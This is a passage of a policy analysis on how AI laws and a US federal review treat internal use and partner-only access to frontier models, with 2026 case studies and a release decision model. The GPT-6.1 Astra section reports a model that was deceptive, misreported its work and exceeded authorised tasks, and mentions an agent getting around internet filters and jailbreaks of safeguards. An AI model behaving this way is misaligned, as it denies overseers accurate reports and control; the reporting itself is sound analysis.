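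Officials had worked out the details of the framework by August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies met at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework, which the administration did not plan to publish. Her sources said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models with openly available weights appear to fall outside the framework, so a developer could avoid review either by publishing a model's weights or by keeping the model to itself.

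Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early versions. The review would then come late in development, perhaps after the company's staff had used the model for weeks, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview.

One reported term would restrict internal use during the review. Submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and Nolan quotes Axios's report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". She infers that a company's own staff might lose some or all of their access while the government evaluates the model. The term could also mean that staff would lose access only to the copy under review and could keep using the model elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right while the framework remains unpublished.

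If Nolan is right, the review stops staff as well as customers from using the model, which makes submission more expensive. Suppose a month's delay in sales costs a company $30 million and a month of internal use is worth $50 million. A one-month review would cost the company $30 million if staff could keep using the model and $80 million if they couldn't. A company that values the model mainly for its own research could avoid the whole cost by never submitting it. Suspending staff access would reduce risk while submitted models are under review, but it would also give some companies a stronger reason to withhold theirs.

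### The export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to the Anthropic statement quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all its customers to comply.

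An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government seems to have feared that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, would give people it had not approved access to Fable's cyber capabilities. Transformer argues that officials wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls because Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it.

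Although the dispute was about release, the directive also restricted internal use. Foreign engineers at Anthropic had to stop using the models for the company's own work, and foreign customers had to stop using them too. A developer therefore can't assume that a federal measure aimed at release will leave internal use unrestricted.

As Anthropic described the directive, however, it did not stop American employees from using the models, even though American customers lost access. Internal use depended on nationality, not on how risky the work was. An American could have used Mythos 5 to help train its successor, while a foreign colleague could not have used it even to fix a minor software fault. The suspension may also have widened the internal-external gap while it lasted, since some staff could use models that no customer had.

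The order's effect on incentives is also mixed. The quoted wording doesn't depend on release, so the department could presumably issue a similar order for an unreleased model. But officials would have to know about the model first, and here they acted after a public launch and a reported jailbreak. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 internal, its foreign staff would probably still have had access. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A company can estimate the cost of a transparency report much more easily than it can plan for a sudden order to withdraw a product, so fear of such an order could be a stronger reason to withhold a model.

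### Three gaps in the 2025 rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) is the most direct comparison of how these rules treat internal use. It examines the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It identifies three gaps: unclear scope, compliance checks made at fixed points while systems keep changing, and regulators' lack of information.

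A federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. It would prohibit a developer that had not complied from deploying its system, but it defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could ignore the requests without facing this penalty, as long as it never released the system.

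One criticism of the state laws is that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively" in the phrase about extensive internal use. The ambiguity is real but matters less than this criticism implies, because the word appears in only one of the ten topics that a framework must cover, and the duties to send internal-use summaries and report incidents don't depend on it. Illinois copied the phrase without defining it. SB 53 requires a yearly review of definitions, but only of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's regulator has the best chance of clarifying the term, since the RAISE Act lets it make rules and consider further reporting duties.

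A released product usually comes in versions, so a regulator can check each new one, but a company can change an internal system every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February retraining it on company data and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, but under the state laws the company decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. If it judges each one to be minor, it discloses nothing until the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code requires signatories to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, but signatories also decide which changes are material.

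Later laws have done little about this. The audit under Illinois's SB 315 will let an outsider check whether a company followed its criteria for reassessing a model, but the company writes those criteria. The federal review happens once, shortly before a model's launch, so it has the same weakness.

Regulators lack information about internal models. When a company releases a model, its users, researchers, journalists and competitors all learn something about it, but outsiders can't learn about an internal model this way. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which a regulator needs information about a model to establish that the law covers it, but can't demand that information until it has established that the law does. Registration in New York solves part of this problem by identifying the developers, and SB 315 in Illinois adds a yearly disclosure statement. California has no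 register.

Even when a regulator knows about a developer, SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the regulator summaries of internal-use risk but not the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify those summaries in either law. They also note that the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers. SB 315 protects them and adds the audit, so it has narrowed this gap more than the other two. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines, which also helps, but only for models that the AI Act covers.

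The federal review would give officials the model itself, which is better evidence than a summary, but only if the developer chose to submit it. By August, members of Congress from both parties were backing another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Under the three state laws, no outsider will have the right to check a company's internal-use summaries against its records until the Illinois auditors start in 2028.

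## Models shared only with selected partners

According to premise 2, a developer can draw much of a model's value without the kind of release that triggers legal duties. It can do so by using the model internally or by sharing it only with selected partners. But selective sharing can still trigger duties in both California and the EU, where supplying the model to a single outside customer can be enough. It works best for a developer that wants to stay outside EU law and has no partners in the EU.

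### Four kinds of access

Developers share unreleased models in four main ways. Legally, the purpose and place of use usually matter more than the number of recipients.

In outside testing, the recipient studies the model itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview this way. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, AISI had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch.

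In a free defensive programme, organisations use the model to find weaknesses in their own software. Paid access is an ordinary sale, except that the developer vets the customers first. A government may get access to review the model before release or to use it for an agency's own work.

| Arrangement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Probably not placing on the market, if it comes before any supply for use | Not deployment, if evaluation is the primary purpose |
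| Free defensive programme | Placing on the market if a partner receives the model for use in the Union | Deployment |
| Paid access for vetted customers | Placing on the market if a customer receives the model for use in the Union | Deployment |
| Access for a government | Depends on whether the agency tests the model or uses it, and where | Not deployment for a review; probably deployment if the agency uses the model for its own work |

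The EU's definition of placing a model on the market sets no minimum number of customers. One of the Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, is copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which might involve only one customer. A free programme can still meet the definition, but a programme limited to American organisations working in America falls outside it.

A developer might claim that its partners are only testing the model. The AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption for its partner programme. That is doubtful, because the partners are scanning software that people already depend on in order to get it repaired, and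 anything they learn about the model is a by-product.

SB 53's exception for development and evaluation is similarly limited, because it applies only when one of these is the primary purpose. A defensive programme does not qualify merely because the developer also learns from it. A government agency is presumably a third party, so if it uses the model to defend its networks, the developer has probably deployed the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so the developer's report does not have to assess them.

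The same small programme can therefore have very different legal consequences in different places. Suppose a large company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to ten vetted firms that use it only in the United States. California requires a transparency report, the main duty that deployment adds there. The EU probably requires nothing. If the company then adds a bank in Frankfurt, it takes on all the EU's duties for a model with systemic risk.

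If the company had trained the model with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. The sale to Frankfurt would still trigger all the EU duties, but SB 53 would not apply to the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named eleven other organisations as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, that such abilities would soon spread, and that defenders should be able to use them first.

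Anthropic published a long system card that day, its first for a model it had not made commercially available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also published technical details of some flaws that software makers had already fixed, and promised a public report on the programme within 90 days. A developer can evidently limit access to a model and still tell the public a great deal about it.

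However, the system card may not have been entirely voluntary. If Project Glasswing counted as deployment, and if the model passed SB 53's computing threshold, California required a transparency report by the day the first partner received access. The report was on time if the partners who had the model in the weeks before 7 April were mainly evaluating it, but late if they were mainly using it to secure their own software. Either way, the law requires only summaries, so much of the system card went beyond its requirements.

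In mid-April, the European Commission said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. The Decoder reported that Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. Her explanation is right only if no partner had received the model for use in the Union, because the Act can apply to a model without a general release.

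By June it was harder to argue that Mythos Preview was outside the Union market. Anthropic was extending the programme to organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA had also obtained access. If ENISA or any company in the Union received the model for defensive work, Anthropic had probably placed it on the market there, even if credits covered the whole bill. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so nobody had to settle the question.

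The arrangement has since become more permanent. On 6 October, Anthropic launched an expanded programme with three tiers of access for security professionals and said that Glasswing members would move into one of them. The programme includes access to Claude Mythos 5.1, among other models.

### GPT-5.6, June 2026

At the US government's request, OpenAI limited its three GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners" when it introduced them on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Sol was the most capable of the three. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* put the number of partners at 20, but OpenAI did not name them.

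The request came from the White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology policy, according to the news outlet SAN. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supplied names and officials gave feedback. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, but that a White House official disputed that it had given OpenAI clearance,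 saying the company needed none.

OpenAI published a system card with the preview. It also set prices and supplied the models through its ordinary developer products, so the preview almost certainly counted as deployment under SB 53. The system card could serve as the required report.

The position in the EU was less clear. The partners were based in the United States, but their employees overseas could use the models too, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. If an American partner let its engineers in Paris use Sol, OpenAI could say that it had supplied an American company in America. The Commission could reply that the supply was partly for use in the Union, which is the test in the definition. The answer mattered little in June, since OpenAI planned a general launch within weeks, but it would matter to a company that meant to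 keep such a programme going for years.

This case gives some support to the worry about release-triggered rules. Government pressure at the point of release delayed it, and none of these reports mentions any limit on OpenAI's own use of the models in the meantime. But the pressure was an informal request, and OpenAI did not respond by keeping the models internal. It said it had accepted the limits as the strongest path to broad availability.

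### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI restricted some of Astra's functions and offered the rest to the public. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

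OpenAI planned to give a small group of "alpha testers" first access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, then admit more defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that OpenAI already trusted with its cyber tools, but OpenAI declined to identify them. OpenAI wanted to see whether the model could help defenders without creating too much risk. The announcement described the tests and safeguards, and OpenAI promised a system card at launch.

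OpenAI does not avoid any release duty by reserving a model's most dangerous functions for users it has checked. The public still gets the model, so OpenAI must publish California's transparency report, and the EU's guidelines treat everything from one pretraining run as a single model. This approach is an alternative to withholding the model because OpenAI can still sell to the whole market while restricting those functions.

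The weakness is that everyone has access to the underlying model, so the restriction depends on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, which used prompts written to defeat those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters and account monitoring to catch requests that Astra's trained refusals miss. By contrast, someone outside the selected partners who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview would first have had to get access to it.

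### What partner access is worth

Vetted access can be a significant source of revenue. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in free or discounted Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

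It is much less clear that partner sales can replace the revenue from general sales. Anthropic charged two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged for Fable 5, for both input and output. To produce the same revenue, the roughly 200 partner organisations would have to buy 40% as many tokens as the whole market would at Fable 5's price, which is a lot to expect even of large organisations.

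OpenAI's objections to the limits on GPT-5.6 also suggest that a company earns much less from 20 partners than from a wide release, since OpenAI would otherwise have had less reason to object. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that OpenAI complained that the limits kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses, and that Altman wrote that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

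Partner sales can still affect the decision to release. They reduce *R*, the value that release would add, because the company is already selling to some of its best customers. Suppose release would add $100 million, the costs unrelated to regulation (*W*) are $70 million and the duties (*D*) cost $20 million. The company releases the model, because $100 million is more than the total cost of $90 million. If it can earn $20 million of that value from selected partners, release adds only $80 million, and the company withholds the model. Without the duties, it would still release it.

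That result holds only if the duties have not already begun. In California, giving partners access triggers the transparency report, so *D* excludes the cost of that report and the company has one less reason to limit access to partners. Under EU law, a company with no partners in the EU would still face most of the cost at release. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for a company that can earn well from partners outside the EU, and weak for one whose main concern is California's report.

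### Time for defenders

Selective access gives defenders a head start over attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a repair and get the repair to everyone who uses the software. If both receive a powerful model on the same day, the attacker can act while the defender is still working through these steps. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, argues that if Anthropic had offered Mythos to anyone with a credit card, attackers would have had unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.

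Independent testing by the AISI provides evidence that the danger was real. According to CMS, Mythos completed an average of 22 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, compared with 16 for the next best model, and was the only model to finish the whole attack. The AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, so the test doesn't establish how much damage a public release would have done.

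Anthropic said that by June partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that confirming, disclosing and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. This strengthens the argument for a head start, because repairs take time however good the model is. It also means the number of flaws found overstates the protection gained so far.

Sharing a model only with selected partners gives defenders a temporary head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Selective access can delay misuse, and its value depends on how much software defenders fix before attackers get a comparable model.

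Outsiders can also gain access to restricted models. A handful of people in a private online forum accessed Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the partner programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited documents and one unnamed source. Access by a few outsiders is much less dangerous than open access for millions, but the incident weakens any claim that vetting prevents unauthorised access.

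### Favoured incumbents and fewer independent users

The first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. CEPS objects that early access went to companies "already large enough to be in the room", and that the head start helps only if it reaches organisations that could not already afford such protection. A small software company has to wait while its larger competitors secure their products. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, says selective distribution creates a bottleneck that could affect Europe's technological sovereignty, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

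Anthropic concedes that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of them. It replies that these partners protect many others, and estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If only a few organisations can have the model at first, it makes sense to start with those whose software many others use. That justifies including Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but not making smaller organisations wait longer than security requires.

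Selective access also leaves fewer people to find a model's faults. OpenAI said it would use the GPT-5.6 preview to learn whether its safeguards blocked misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. Twenty organisations approved by the government can't test either as thoroughly as the public would. Partners chosen for security work are unlikely to notice that a model gives poor medical advice. Those who want to keep their access may also hesitate to criticise the developer in public.

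Selected partners sometimes report faults. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the authorities that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's June models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Amazon's cloud business was one of the Glasswing launch partners, so being in the programme evidently did not stop the company from raising the problem. But Amazon has its own security researchers and enough commercial power to risk a dispute with Anthropic, and most of the people who would find faults in a released model have neither.

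## Why developers withhold models, and how much the rules weigh

According to premise 3, developers make some release decisions differently when they can avoid or postpone legal duties. This is hard to test, because a developer usually has several reasons to withhold a model and tends to announce the one that makes the company look best. None of the documented cases shows a developer keeping a finished frontier model from everyone to avoid a rule. But rules have kept models out of Europe. A rule that delays release can also burden a developer far more than one that only requires a report.

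### Reasons that don't depend on a release rule

Developers withheld models for safety before the current rules existed. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei worried about what the model might do and wanted to avoid starting a race. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 was law at the time, so neither can explain the decision. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei has also said that the company held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

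Computing power is another constraint, because the chips used to serve customers could also train the next model. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a warning in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 that the company may fail to train competitive models or serve its customers properly if it can't get enough computing power or divides it badly. A developer short of computing power might delay a model that needs a lot of it to run, even if no law applied to the model.

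Release also exposes a model to copying through distillation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers be able to report distillation attacks to a government agency. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It isn't clear how much of this catching up depends on distillation, but if much of it does, each release shortens the developer's own lead.

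A developer may also want to deny competitors a research tool, as Delaney and Acharya argued, or to hide what its research has made possible. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, thezvi interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop their own successors. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds.

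Governments can delay a release without a law, as happened with GPT-5.6. They can also restrict who sees a model before release. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their September models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Both companies still launched the models, so the request limited foreign testing but not public access.

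Finally, a developer may fear lawsuits or a public backlash. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could face claims over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer might therefore hold a model back to avoid provoking new laws. This motive is loosely a response to regulation, but rewriting today's release-triggered rules would not remove it.

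### The counterfactual test

Since these reasons overlap, a rule caused a developer to withhold a model only if the developer would have decided differently without the rule about whether, when or to whom to release it. Evidence that the rule made release more expensive isn't enough to show this.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a rule, but some facts can help show whether it withheld a model to avoid that rule. Restricting its own staff's access suggests that the company fears the model, since avoiding a duty triggered by release doesn't require that restriction. A company that only wanted to avoid a local rule would release the model wherever the rule doesn't apply. It would also gain nothing by withholding a model if its duties for that model had already begun.

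Internal documents written before the decision would be much better evidence of why a developer withheld a model than its public explanations, because no company benefits from announcing that it is avoiding a law. The documents would be especially useful if they compared release dates with and without the rule.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026 but shelved the release on 28 September, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying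 within scope and on telling users about its work.

Withholding GPT-6.1 spared OpenAI few duties. A system card would have met California's requirements, and the federal review was voluntary. Most of the EU duties would already have applied if GPT-6.1 came from the same pretraining run as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI would very likely have shelved the model even without these rules. The agent overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, which is a commercial defect as well as a safety problem in a product meant for businesses.

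The law may have mattered in another way, by making it riskier for OpenAI to release a faulty model. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and asked a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate subcommittee was also about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, which added to the risk. If the lawsuit and hearing influenced the decision, they had the effect that supporters of regulation want, which is different from leading a company to keep a sound model internal to avoid paperwork.

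Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI would keep the base model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Jain's remark that the bar is particularly high for models released to users implies a lower bar for internal ones. But OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models at the time, after an agent got around its internet filters. It would have had no reason to pause training if its only aim had been to avoid rules triggered by release.

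### Anthropic's hold on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps that Anthropic had already taken, including a hold on releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described the hold as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* described it more narrowly, as a delay in releasing some frontier models until Anthropic could better detect and prevent misuse.

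Customers can misuse a model only once it is released, so a company worried about misuse could reasonably keep using its models internally. A company avoiding the duties triggered by release would do the same, so a company's stated reason can't settle why it withholds its models.

Anthropic's treatment of internal use is more informative. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January as well, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident caused this delay. Neither postponement avoids a duty triggered by release, and both give up some of the research value that withholding is supposed to preserve. However, UNN doesn't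 name the internal model or say how long its full deployment was delayed, so the loss of research value could have been small.

Amodei also wants the law to cover internal use. His proposal would require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and would let regulators block either step, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This would be an odd request from a company that withheld models to exploit the lack of rules on internal use. But asking for a law commits Anthropic to little until Congress acts, and having already slowed down, it would benefit if its rivals had to do the same, so the delays to its own work are better evidence of its motive.

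Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and can't check when it starts. The prospectus disclosed the training delay on 26 October, five weeks before the essay presented it as a safety measure. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the sacrifice, but they suggest that the hidden motive was marketing rather than avoiding a rule.

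Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.6 is a known case of a developer withholding a model to avoid regulation. Anthropic cited the danger of misuse, and OpenAI was responding to a government request that it disliked. The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence against premise 3, because SB 53 and the EU's power to impose fines took effect only in 2026. A developer that successfully avoided a rule by withholding a model might also never mention the model, so outsiders wouldn't know to investigate.

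### A decision rule

Even without a documented case, it is possible to work out how expensive a rule would have to be to change a profit-seeking developer's decision. In a simple version, the developer releases a model if:

*m*(*T* − *d*) − *F* − *L* > *vT*

- *m* is the monthly margin from selling the model.
- *T* is the model's commercial life in months, counted from when it is ready to sell.
- *d* is the delay in months that the rule causes.
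- *F* is the cost of compliance, such as writing reports.
- *L* is the expected cost of liability and of losing a lead over competitors.
- *v* is the monthly value of using the same computing power internally.

The left side is what the developer earns from release, and the right side is what it earns by keeping the computing power for its own work. This is the earlier comparison between *R* and *W* + *D* in more detail. The value of release (*R*) is *mT*, the costs unrelated to the duties (*W*) are *vT* + *L*, and the cost of the duties (*D*) is *md* + *F*.

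Suppose that *m* is $1.5 billion, *T* is four months, *F* is $0.05 billion and *L* is zero. Without a delay, releasing the model earns $6 billion in sales less $0.05 billion for compliance, or $5.95 billion. Dividing by four gives a break-even *v* of about $1.49 billion a month. If internal use is worth less than that, the developer should release the model.

A one-month delay reduces sales by $1.5 billion, 30 times the cost of the paperwork. This lowers the earnings from release to $4.45 billion and the break-even value of *v* to about $1.11 billion a month. The delay therefore leads any developer that values internal use at between $1.11 billion and $1.49 billion a month to withhold a model it would otherwise have released.

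| Costs of release | Break-even *v* (per month) |
|---|---|
| None | $1.50 billion |
| Paperwork only | $1.49 billion |
| Paperwork and a one-month delay | $1.11 billion |
| Paperwork and a two-month delay | $0.74 billion |
| Paperwork, no delay, and *L* of $2 billion | $0.99 billion |

The paperwork alone lowers the break-even value by less than 1%, so it would change the decision only for a developer that was already almost indifferent. This supports the earlier conclusion that California's transparency report is a weak reason to withhold a model.

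Developers can also reduce *F* by doing only the minimum the law requires. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as the "real" one. If companies can satisfy a disclosure law with so little effort, they have less reason to avoid it by withholding models, but the public also gets less from the disclosure.

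The last row of the table shows that liability can matter more than a month's delay. A 5% chance of a $40 billion loss would make *L* $2 billion. *L* includes only the liability that release adds, because a company can also be sued if an internal model breaks into someone else's systems.

### How realistic the figures are

The figures are illustrative, but their scale is plausible for one of the largest developers. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. A $1.5 billion margin on one new model would be about a quarter of a month's revenue.

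Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Most of that cost doesn't affect the comparison, because the developer pays for the chips whether customers or staff use them. For a smaller company, *m* would be much lower.

Four months is a short commercial life, but models become outdated quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

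The value of internal use is the hardest figure to estimate. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The one-month delay matters when *v* is between a third and a half of that monthly payment. Anthropic uses such capacity for customers as well as research, so the contract shows only that sums of this size are realistic.

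The decision rule probably overstates the effect of delay. It assumes that the computing power set aside for customers earns nothing while they wait. If staff can use it during that time, the developer gains *vd*, and the condition for release becomes:

(*m* − *v*)(*T* − *d*) > *F* + *L*

With a one-month delay and the same figures, the break-even value of *v* is about $1.48 billion, almost the same as without a delay. After using the model internally for a month, the developer has the same reason to sell it as before, so a review like this postpones release but rarely cancels it.

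The first formula, which gives the larger effect, applies again if the computing power sits idle or if staff also lose access to the model, as Nolan thinks they might during the federal review.

A 30-day review is also long relative to the pace of competition. According to Epoch AI, the median time a model leads its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, is about seven weeks. The review would take up about 60% of that time, which could be a serious loss for a developer whose customers pay mainly to have the best model.

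However, most models keep selling after they lose first place, and rivals may face the same review. If every developer starts selling a month later, each can lead for as long as before. A developer loses most when it submits to a voluntary review and its rivals don't.

### Models withheld from Europe

The best systematic evidence on regulation and release comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

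The study found that 11% of the releases came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK. The most capable models usually arrived on time. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index, and the EU waited only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European developers could use that model through Anthropic's programming interface from the start.

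The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as scarce computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. If these attributions are right, rules change decisions about release. But the researchers relied on public sources, which include companies' own explanations. Euronews (2026) notes that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules when products arrive late, and a company that wants weaker rules has an interest in doing so.

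Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than those that handle only text. The obstacles were greater in the EU than in the UK, although the two have broadly similar laws. The study suggests that tougher enforcement and slower guidance in the EU explain the difference. Uncertainty about a rule can therefore delay release even where the written duties are much the same.

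The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. They cautioned that enforcement could change this, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how developers will behave now that the Commission can fine them.

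Delays became less common over time, and the study found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that reached either market late. In that period, developers gave several models, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

Premise 3 is about models withheld from everyone, but the study measures only withholding from a region, because every model in its dataset had been released somewhere. A model that a company kept entirely internal to avoid a rule would not appear in the data.

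Regional withholding is also much cheaper than withholding a model everywhere. Suppose a model could earn $300 million in the EU and $6 billion worldwide over its commercial life, and complying with an EU rule costs $400 million. The company would lose money by entering the EU, so it sells only elsewhere. Withholding the model from everyone would sacrifice $6 billion to save $400 million, which makes sense only if internal use is worth almost as much as worldwide sales. The 11% figure therefore doesn't show how often developers would withhold a model from everyone. A model released late in Europe also still gets outside scrutiny in the United States, unlike one kept inside the company.

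### Companies that stay below disclosure thresholds

Securities law is a useful comparison because researchers can observe companies on both sides of a threshold. In the United States, some disclosure and governance duties apply only to companies whose public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, exceeds a certain amount. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu looked for companies that stayed just below these thresholds.

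"Regulatory Costs of Being Public: Evidence from Bunching Estimation" finds significantly more listed companies than expected just below the size thresholds at which disclosure and governance rules take effect, a pattern economists call bunching. From the amount of bunching, the paper estimates that the rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value. It also concludes that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies in the United States.

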